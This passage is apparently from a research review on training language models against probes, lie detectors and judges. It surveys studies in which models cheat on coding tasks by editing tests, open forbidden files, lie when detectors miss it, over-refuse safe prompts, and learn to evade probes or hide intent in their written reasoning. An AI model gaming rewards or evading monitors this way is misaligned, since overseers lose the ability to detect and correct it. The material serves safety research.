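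Suppose a model either cheats, which earns a reward of 1.0, or answers honestly, which earns 0.6. The probe gives an honest answer a score of 0 and a cheat a score of h, which starts at 2. The penalty is half the score if the score is positive, and zero otherwise. The model starts by cheating half the time, and training can adjust h and the log-odds of cheating.

If p is the chance of cheating, the average reward is p(1 − 0.5h) + 0.6(1 − p). With a step size of 1, each update changes the log-odds of cheating by p(1 − p)(0.4 − 0.5h). If gradients pass through the probe, the activation term also lowers h by 0.5p.

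| Updates | Cheating, gradients through the probe | Cheat's score | Cheating, score as reward only | Cheat's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.9 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 43% | 0 | 21% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 67% | 0 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 81% | 0 | 7% | 2.0 |

Both methods reduce cheating at first. When gradients pass through the probe, the cheat's score falls below 0.8 after about six updates. The penalty is then less than the extra 0.4 that cheating earns, so cheating becomes more common again. When the score is used only as a reward, it stays at 2 and cheating continues to decline.

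In the example, training can change how often the model cheats without affecting h. In a real network, the same weights determine both its activations and its output words, so updates from the sampling term change the activations too.

### Keeping the reader still

As Fel and colleagues point out, removing the activation term doesn't freeze the probe's readings. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that an original probe became less accurate even when reinforcement learning didn't involve a probe. If this drift happens to lower the probe's scores for some cheats, the sampling term will make those cheats more common.

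Developers can prevent this drift from affecting the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the finished answer and the probe scores the copy's activations, so the same text always gets the same score.

| Use of the score | Direct pressure on the activations the probe reads | Can the score of a fixed text change? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss, with gradients | Yes | Yes |
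| As a reward, read from the model in training | No | Yes, through drift |
| As a reward, read from a frozen copy | No | No |

A frozen copy doesn't remove the pressure to write text that the probe misses. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the combined reward as r − λs, where r is the task reward, s is the probe's score and λ is the weight on that score. With this reward, the formula from the example with 32 answers gives each answer a share proportional to π₀·exp((r − λs)/b). That example assumed that the probe detects the same answers throughout training, which a frozen copy guarantees. The example's result therefore applies here too. When the KL penalty was light enough, the one cheat that the probe missed came to dominate.

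A frozen copy also lacks some of the advantages of a probe on the trained model. It can't detect a plan that the trained model represents internally but doesn't reveal in its text, and it doesn't gain any knowledge the trained model acquires later. In effect, it is a text classifier built from the original model's knowledge. In a comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda compared ordinary reward models to probes, since many of them are language models with a linear readout on the last layer. He noted that developers have trained against reward models for years without any obvious disaster for interpretability.

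### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* used this frozen arrangement to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B-IT for long answers to questions in subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe located factual claims in each answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the estimate reached 0.7, the model had to decide in a separate exchange whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim.

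Two more probes supplied the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers had trained both to imitate the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original Gemma also judged the text directly, so a vague or unreadable correction earned little or nothing. Over the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search throughout.

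The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it sampled 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose the best. The trained model's answers without any corrections accounted for 10 percentage points of this reduction. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% even without reinforcement learning, so about half of the benefit didn't depend on it.

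Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to evade the reward probes. They used the probes to choose among the trained model's corrections, running them once on the original model's activations and once on the trained model's own. The success rates were almost the same, though this comparison used a single training run. The model also made about as many factual claims as before, roughly 63 per answer, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. The researchers conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier than fooling the probes, but accept that more optimisation could change this.

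The model did learn to exploit a gap in the reward, which gave credit for correcting or retracting claims but not for keeping a true one. When the probe flagged a true claim by mistake, the original model left it intact 29% to 44% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. These false alarms occurred only about once per answer, so they had a limited effect on the total. Freezing the copy couldn't have prevented this, because the model was responding to what the reward gave credit for.

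### A forbidden file

To compare the options directly, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model read the numbers from a file, and its prompt gave a range containing the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the prompt told the model not to open it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and at least 0.8 on any later attempt.

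The model could also earn full marks without opening the forbidden file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Fel and colleagues count any solution as honest if the model didn't open the file, including any that relied on this pattern.

Each attempt's score was its highest reading along a cheating direction at any token. The training subtracted more from an attempt's reward the further its score was above the average of 31 other attempts at the same problem. One version read the score from the model being trained and passed gradients through it. Another read the score from the same model without passing gradients. A third read the score from a larger, frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, using that model's own cheating direction. The results are averages over three runs.

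Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Discarding every attempt that opened the file prevented the cheating in only one of three runs. Every version that used the internal score suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of problems honestly.

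Fel and colleagues measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on allowed and forbidden file openings, so guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates with gradients through the score, it fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Without those gradients, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But a refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so a uniform shift in scores could explain part of the fall. But the direction also turned more when gradients passed through the score. The average cosine between the refitted direction and the original was 0.53, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the other models. The direction still changed substantially in those other models, which suggests that reinforcement learning moves the concept to some extent whatever developers do with the probe.

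The damaged probe did not mean that the model had learned to cheat undetected. Fel and colleagues also tested the models on chess puzzles, without having trained them on chess. A forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, and the ordinarily trained model opened it in 99%. Every model trained with an internal score, including the one trained with gradients through the score, opened it in at most 0.4%.

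Countdown was a fairly easy test in this respect, because honest play could earn as much reward as opening the file. Once the model had learned to play honestly, it had little to gain from a cheat that the probe missed. In the small example, cheating always earned more than honesty, so the model gained from re-encoding the cheat so that the probe missed it.

### Harmful requests

In a second comparison, Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, using the same two models and the same KL penalty. Libon and colleagues' method passes gradients through a probe and refits it after every update. Fel and colleagues compared this with a reward based on the average difference between harmful and safe answers in a frozen copy of the original model. Each token's reward depended on the harm scores from that token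 onward, so the model was also penalized for early words that led to a harmful answer.

For each method, the researchers chose the least harmful model that kept at least 95% of its general abilities and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
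| Mistral 7B, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward made the models much less harmful but also more likely to refuse safe prompts. They refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with Libon and colleagues' method. The increase in refusals was larger on safe prompts that were not used to choose the model. Mistral answered 67% of these after training on the reward and 91% after training with gradients through the probe.

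The two methods differ in more than their gradients, so Fel and colleagues ran closer comparisons. Over 50 updates with gradients passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they refitted the probe used in training. When they used the same probe as a reward instead, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also took a method that influenced the model only through its choice of words and added a penalty whose gradients passed through the original probe. This change alone lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

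The penalty came from a probe at layer 19, but original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient also changed the earlier layers. So a developer couldn't have avoided the problem by keeping a second original probe in reserve a few layers away.

Movement of the concept doesn't fully explain the damage either. On Mistral, the average difference between harmful and safe activations turned by up to 62 degrees with gradients through the probe. But it also turned by about 50 degrees with the frozen reward, and the original probe still worked, because a concept can spread into directions that the probe ignores. For example, if a probe uses only the first entry of the activations and the average difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2), the direction turns by 45 degrees but the gap in the probe's score is still 2.

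After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to score harmful answers below safe ones. With the frozen reward, its AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. But by then the models trained with the frozen reward were answering harmful requests with the moralising and repeated refusals described earlier, and Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts and Llama 58%. Fel and colleagues say of this, "The pressure moves to the text", and add that a KL penalty or a length limit is still needed to contain it.

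The harmfulness results come from one run per setting. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it advertises a platform for "intentional model design" in *Build AI models the way you write software* and describes using interpretability to improve customers' models in its funding announcement. Goodfire tuned more settings for its own reward than for Libon and colleagues' method, which may have made that reward's harmfulness scores look better. The result for the original probe is less sensitive to tuning, since the probe's AUROC ended between 0.52 and 0.74 at every strength of the gradient penalty and between 0.81 and 0.86 at every strength of the frozen reward.

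Wehner and Fritz, working outside Goodfire, found a weaker difference in the same direction. A toxicity probe was slightly less accurate after training that passed gradients through it than after training that used it only to choose between answers. They speculate that the gradients let the model learn to evade the probe directly. But the two methods also used different training data and objectives, so this is only weak evidence that the gradients caused the difference.

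### A reward that can't rewrite beliefs

Byrnes's argument about human compassion gives a more general reason to keep the training signal away from whatever the interpretability tool reads. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes beliefs and desires as separate in the brain. He argues that rewards directly change only the desires, so the beliefs that the tool reads stay readable.

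In a correction dated 13 February 2026, Byrnes wrote that rewards would still reinforce a deceptive plan that the tool happens to miss. The sampling term has the same effect in a language model. Byrnes added that a plan that only partly avoids the alarm may get slightly more reward than one that doesn't, so the system could move towards full evasion in small steps. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than ordinary training against a probe, because the reward can't directly create an undetected plan.

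Using a probe's score only as a reward doesn't give a language model this separation, because the sampling term still updates the weights that compute the activations. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model comes closer, since rewards can't change the copy. But the probe then reads the copy's beliefs about the text, not the trained model's. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which limits a training signal to chosen weights, so that rewards from the interpretability tool would update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that nobody knows whether language models have such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the models less capable.

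Another commenter proposed making the calculation that fits the probe part of the loss, so that gradients would pass through it too and each update would account for how the probe changes in response. The model would then gain nothing by moving a concept to a new linear direction, because the refitted probe would detect it there. The commenter acknowledged that the model could still evade the probe by encoding the concept nonlinearly, as Fel and colleagues' small network did when they refitted the erased direction often enough.

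### Could reward-only training break more probes?

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that using a probe's score as a reward might be worse than passing gradients through the probe. The commenter thought the gradients would probably just stop one specific probe from detecting anything, while evasion learned through reinforcement learning might "generalize to more probes". Nanda replied that he would rather see experiments than rely on such intuitions.

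This has a plausible explanation. The activation term points to the one direction that the probe reads, so the easiest way to lower the score may not affect other probes at all. The sampling term gives no such direction, so the model can lower its score only by writing something different. If it finds a way to word harmful or dishonest answers that gets a low score from one probe, the same wording may well get low scores from others.

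The Goodfire experiments don't show this happening. In both, reward-only training left the original linear probe mostly intact, and refitted probes worked well. On the harmfulness task, nonlinear probes detected little that linear ones didn't, whichever method the researchers used. But these tests used existing text from the original model or a public dataset, so they would not have revealed a new way of wording answers that evades several probes at once.

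Reward-only training can teach a model to evade the probe it trains against, as it did in Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation*. Taufeeque and colleagues also observed evasion when they trained with a deception probe. Removing the activation term takes away the most direct route to evasion, but the task may still reward the behaviour that the probe is meant to catch.

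## When does training with a detector make the behaviour better?

In experiments where a model could do well by behaving honestly, training with a detector has produced both honest models and models that evade the detector, sometimes within the same study. The outcome depended on the detector, the penalty, the training method and how much reward the model could get by behaving honestly.

An early success used very little optimisation. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) fitted a linear probe for sycophancy on a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Another language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the comment with the highest adjusted reward. They measured how much more often the feedback turned positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed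 to dislike it. Choosing from more comments widened this gap under the ordinary reward and narrowed it under the adjusted one. Neither model's weights changed during this process, so neither model could learn to represent sycophancy in a way the probe would miss.

### How many lies the detector catches

Cundy and Gleave put a lie detector under much more pressure by rewarding their models more for an undetected lie than for the truth. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant has been told in its instructions that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

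The researchers fitted the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They varied the share of lies it caught from about 35% to nearly 100% by moving its threshold. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

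| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

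With the 57% detector, a model that copied the simulated raters' preferences would have lied a little over a third of the time, and the GRPO model lied far more often than that. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. A GRPO model tries many answers and gets feedback on each, so it can learn which lies go unflagged, whereas a DPO model sees only one pair of answers per question and mostly learns the raters' average preference.

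The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of the models' answers were undetected lies when the KL weight was below 0.05, while heavier weights brought lying down towards zero. The KL weight made much less difference with a detector that caught about 91%. This is roughly the pattern in the example with 32 answers, where a light KL penalty let a rare undetected cheat take over.

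The result for good detectors may not hold for stronger models. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model in GRPO, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate, presumably because the reward model had learned more about the few lies the detector missed. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, although lie detectors tend to be more accurate on them. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a held-out detector to check the result. They doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models would find such a strong penalty practical, since those developers are using lighter and lighter KL penalties.

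### How heavy the penalty is

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied coding models trained with deception probes. Wong, Engels and Nanda note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that some of this training led to honesty and some to evasion. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same form of penalty and varied its weight, showing how much one coding task needed.

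They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with prompts that told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The model could cheat, for example by changing the tests or writing out the expected answers. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, and training subtracted the detector's score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight λ. The detector read activations the model had already computed while writing its code. The table shows results on problems not used in training, averaged over checkpoints from steps 20 to 120. The figures without a penalty differ because the runs used two training settings and two KL weights.

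| Penalty weight λ | KL weight | Cheating share of passing solutions, no penalty | Same, with penalty | Honest passes per attempt, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 91.3% | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 81.6% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 9.5% |

The rewards explain the jump between weights of 1 and 2. An honest attempt that fails the tests earns about zero. A cheat that passes with a detector score of 0.9 earns 0.55 at λ = 0.5, 0.1 at λ = 1 and −0.8 at λ = 2. Of these weights, only λ = 2 makes a detected cheat earn less than an honest failure. The model solved fewer than a third of problems honestly, so its alternative to cheating was usually an honest failure.

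In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty a thousand times lighter made no visible difference at λ = 10. Their activation detectors were accurate, ranking cheating solutions above honest ones within each problem about 98% of the time. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this accuracy is why the lighter penalty made no difference, since their own KL penalty mattered less with a better detector.

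The choice of detector mattered more when the penalty was lighter. The researchers compared their generation-time detector with a self-report probe from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which the model is asked afterwards whether it responded truthfully and the probe reads its activations after a fixed "Yes". At a penalty weight of λ = 10, the two gave similar results. At λ = 2, cheating made up 2.4% of passing solutions with the generation-time detector and 15.5% with the self-report probe. When the researchers continued training at λ = 1 to 360 steps, the figures late in training were 0% and 50.9%. At λ = 0.5, though, the self-report probe did better.

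"Honest" here means only that a judge found no shortcut in a solution that passed the visible tests. With a penalty, 16% to 17% of attempts also passed a hidden set of tests, so many of the honest solutions were wrong, even though the judge found no shortcut in them. Without a penalty, 3% to 6% of attempts also passed the hidden tests.

### Whether the errors have a pattern

Two detectors that are equally accurate before training can give very different results when a model trains against them. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, where the model could either solve a problem or overwrite the function that ran the tests. They ran each setting with ten random seeds. When they penalised answers flagged by a probe or by a language-model judge, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

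They then simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern, so the model can't learn which cheats will go undetected and can only respond to the average reward. A passing solution earned 3.5 and detection subtracted 3, so with the 90% monitor a cheat earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts earned about 1.25 on average, even though only about 35% of them succeeded.

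Real detectors make fewer learnable errors if developers fit them to the right examples. Wong and colleagues fitted their basic probe on other datasets. They fitted another on outputs from three unmonitored runs of the coding task itself, and it suppressed cheating much better. When they repeated the three runs with this probe in place, the model didn't cheat in any of them, and the probe gave the same text the same score on the trained model as on the original. With seven new random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but it scored the same text 0.32 lower on the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic probe's score had shifted by 0.24. Training with a probe can therefore improve the model's behaviour while making the probe a less reliable monitor.

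The labels used to fit the detector also matter. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors fitted on all attempts to cheat with detectors fitted only on attempts that fooled the tests. When the model could edit the tests, activation detectors and the self-report probe detected attempts with AUROCs of 0.96 to nearly 1 if they were fitted on all attempts. If they were fitted only on successful attempts, their AUROCs ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, because their training data labelled failed cheating as acceptable. A penalty based on detectors fitted only on successes would leave failed cheating largely unpunished.

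The accuracy of language-model judges before training was again a poor guide to how well training with them worked. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B as the judge. Asking the judges to reason before judging helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

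Training against one judge also made held-out judges less accurate. In three runs where the training judge lost 43% of its accuracy, three held-out judges lost 30% to 34%. A detector of a different type may be a better check. Jiang and colleagues trained a model against a simple classifier based on word frequencies, whose AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions, but their activation detector, which they had not used in this run, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

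### Penalising answers or discarding them

Wong and colleagues also varied how the monitor's output affected training. Light penalties, and thresholds that flagged few answers, did not reduce cheating. As the monitor accounted for more of the reward, fewer runs cheated, but the probe's readings shifted further. At the extreme, a penalty that was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer left 40% of runs producing almost only wrong answers.

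The probe's readings did not shift at all when the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. But some of these runs still learned to cheat, as did most runs in Fel and colleagues' forbidden-file experiment. Discarding flagged answers did not help when the researchers used judges instead of a probe.

The example with 32 answers suggests why. If developers discard the 16 detected cheats, 15 honest answers worth 0.6 and one undetected cheat worth 1.0 remain, with an average of 0.625. Every honest answer is slightly below average, so the first update reinforces only the cheat. With the penalty, the low scores of the detected cheats kept honest answers just above average. Discarding flagged answers removes the pressure on the probe, but it also removes those low scores.

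The shifts that Wong and colleagues saw in their probe's readings conflict with some earlier results. They passed no gradients through the probe, and they note that *The Obfuscation Atlas* did not find that ordinary reward penalties were enough to cause such shifts. In Goodfire's experiments, too, the original probe mostly kept working when its score served only as a reward. One possible reason for the difference is that Goodfire's model could earn full marks honestly, while Wong and colleagues' model initially solved only about 20% of its problems. No one has yet tested this by changing only the difficulty and comparing how far the probe's readings shift. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the shift also came late, after cheating had become the dominant behaviour.

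### When honest work earns enough

Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues built two easier sets of problems, and the untrained model solved 49% of the easiest set. On that set, the model learned to cheat in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with all unmonitored runs on the standard set, and cheating appeared about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed the results little, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

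Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how much reward an honest answer needs. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. Answering "correct" always earns a reward b, whether or not the function works. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. If the model's attempts to do this succeed with probability p, answering honestly about a buggy function earns more on average when pr > b. One model started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r had to exceed about 1.36.

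Across seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty did not collapse in any run that started above this threshold. Some runs that started slightly below it also recovered, because practice raised p during training. Training that rewarded honesty too much caused a different error. When pr was three times b, two code models called about half of all correct functions buggy. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the checker was a program rather than a probe, but the condition is close to Nanda's.

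Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes in two other tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced hard examples with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and discarded answers that a probe flagged. In a medical chat task, the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe lowered the rate of this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, to about the rate of a model trained without reward for agreeing. The model's medical accuracy hardly changed.

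In the other task, the model wrote biographies and could score well by inventing details. The improved judge lowered the rate of invention by 86.2 points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the inventions in the data it was fitted on but only about 30% of those that appeared during training, so it was too weak for the way it was used to make much difference. The easier data and the discarding made its result slightly worse.

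### Probes that fail without being trained against

*The Obfuscation Atlas* also applied deception probes to models that had been trained by reinforcement learning without using the probes. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the probes' average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on tasks from other domains. This is worse than guessing, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

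Jayabahu shows that a truth probe can score below chance for a simpler reason than the models ceasing to represent the truth or beginning to hide it. In his experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. If developers fit the probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer always match, so the probe may learn to detect either one. In conversations with a rival the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned to detect the required answer will rank those conversations in exactly the wrong order.

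This happened with Gemma-2-9B, which learned to lie to every rival. Averaged over three training runs, a probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, while a probe fitted on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had twice as many examples, and it might just have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the result shows that the information was in the activations. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance isn't enough by itself to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that this explains the drop in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

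Refitting a probe doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe refitted on honest conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on the dishonest ones, while an older, unchanged probe had 0.986. Both were perfect on honest conversations. Developers who refit a probe to audit a trained model therefore need labelled examples of dishonesty from that model as well as honest examples.

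Other evidence also suggests that the information often survives. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, probes refitted on the coding task in *The Obfuscation Atlas* still separated cheating from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. In their own logic task, ten models had collapsed into bluffing, which means they gave the verdict the reward never checked even when it was false. A probe fitted before training still ranked true and false cases with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the scores had moved so far that the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the false cases at its original threshold. A penalty that depended on that threshold would have missed most of the bluffs.

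### Keeping a concept out of what the model learns

All the methods so far score individual answers, so they can't work if no single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Fel and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the language model OLMo 3 with DPO. Most of the training pairs compared an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, and the strong model was over ten times as sycophantic as the weak one. After training, OLMo more often abandoned its answer to a factual question when the user objected. Yet a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and removing 30,000 pairs chosen by a probe reduced the effect only slightly.

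Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model's reliance on sycophancy. They used the Gradient × Input penalty from the bird experiments to limit how much the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer depended on the activation's position along a sycophancy direction. Training could still widen the margin using any other difference between the answers, so the penalty didn't oppose the task as a whole.

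With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on general benchmarks. Filtering the data and changing the rewards worked little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced both sycophancy and the gains. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Some reliance penalties failed, including the Shuffle penalty, which had done well on the birds. After training, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.931, and a refitted probe was perfect.

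Casademunt and colleagues (2025) try to make a model learn a task without using certain concepts. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes labelled directions for those concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning (*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, 2026). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) independently tested whether the method could remove the biases that fine-tuning on a narrow topic had left in several models. It reduced the biases only modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model.

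*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a similar operation. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one subject can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found a small set of directions in it that separated reckless speakers from cautious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then produced misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. Deleting those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, while deleting the same number of random directions gave a rate of 27.5%. Deleting the reckless-versus-cautious directions only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment.

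The deletion also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero, although some fall was inevitable because this score used the same judge's ratings as the main result. If developers had wanted the narrow behaviour, the method would have prevented them from teaching it. Nadaf also cites a result by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing the activations away from a similar direction, instead of deleting it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

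The benefit may also wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised selected internal features to prevent the same kind of misalignment. This worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. The forbidden concept in Fel and colleagues' small networks returned in a similar way, though the return of a behaviour doesn't by itself show that the model re-encoded anything.

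### Conditions and outcomes

Most of these results come from one study or from models far smaller than those at the frontier, as the last column shows.

| Condition | Observed outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detector catches over 90% of lies | With GRPO, 8% of answers were lies at a 95% detection rate and 93% at a 57% rate | Single study, one dataset, 8B model (Cundy and Gleave) |
| Training on fixed pairs of answers (DPO) | Lies stayed below 25%; toxic replies fell from 23% to 14–15% | Two small studies, 8B and 1B models, the second with one run per setting (Cundy and Gleave; Wehner and Fritz) |
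| Strong KL penalty | Much less lying with a mediocre detector, little effect with a good one | Two studies, 8B models (Cundy and Gleave; Jiang and colleagues) |
| A detected cheat earns less than an honest failure | Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5% with the activation detectors | Single study, 8B model (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Probe fitted on cheating in the same task | Less cheating than with a general probe, but the probe's readings still shifted in new runs | Single study, 4B model (Wong and colleagues) |
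| Flagged answers discarded, not penalised | Probe's readings stayed stable, but some runs still cheated | Single study for the probe's readings, 4B model (Wong and colleagues) |
| Honest work succeeds often or earns enough | Fewer runs cheated; honesty didn't collapse above the predicted threshold | Two studies, models up to 4B (Wong and colleagues; Bottman and Oblomkov) |
| Probe refitted throughout, no reward for the behaviour | Less harmful and dishonest text, still readable by new probes | 7B to 14B models, short runs (*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*) |
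| Penalty on relying on a concept the task doesn't need | Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and general abilities still improved | Single study, 7B to 32B models (Fel and colleagues) |
| Concept deleted during fine-tuning | Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, but the trained behaviour also disappeared; another test found only a modest effect on bias | Mixed results, the larger effect from a single study of one 14B model (Nadaf) |

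## What has happened when a model's written reasoning was graded?

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, just as they fit probes, to learn what a model is doing when its answer alone doesn't show it. If they also score the reasoning and train the model on the score, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally trained on such scores while developing models they later released, so some of the evidence comes from full-scale training runs.

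### Text instead of activations

Grading a model's written reasoning is only partly like training against a probe. The model samples its reasoning one token at a time, as it does its answer. A grader scores the sampled words, so only the sampling term applies, as when developers use a probe's score as a reward. A KL penalty can also apply directly to the reasoning, but not to activations. And people can read the reasoning without needing labelled examples to fit a probe.

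A model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines this problem. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview cites studies in which models left important, unflattering information out of their reasoning.

The update relies on a weaker claim. A model can do only a limited amount of work in one pass through its layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to be written out. If the reasoning doesn't mention a topic, Anthropic expects that the model hasn't thought about it at length. When the company replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't using a code hidden in the wording on those problems. A model that omits a complicated plan from its written reasoning should therefore execute the plan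 less well, which is a form of obfuscation tax, though omitting a simple thought may not hurt its performance at all.

### OpenAI's advice

In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model for reasoning about cheating. This reduced the cheating, but the model hid its intent in almost all the cheating that remained. Hiding was easier because the monitor read only the model's reasoning, not its actions.

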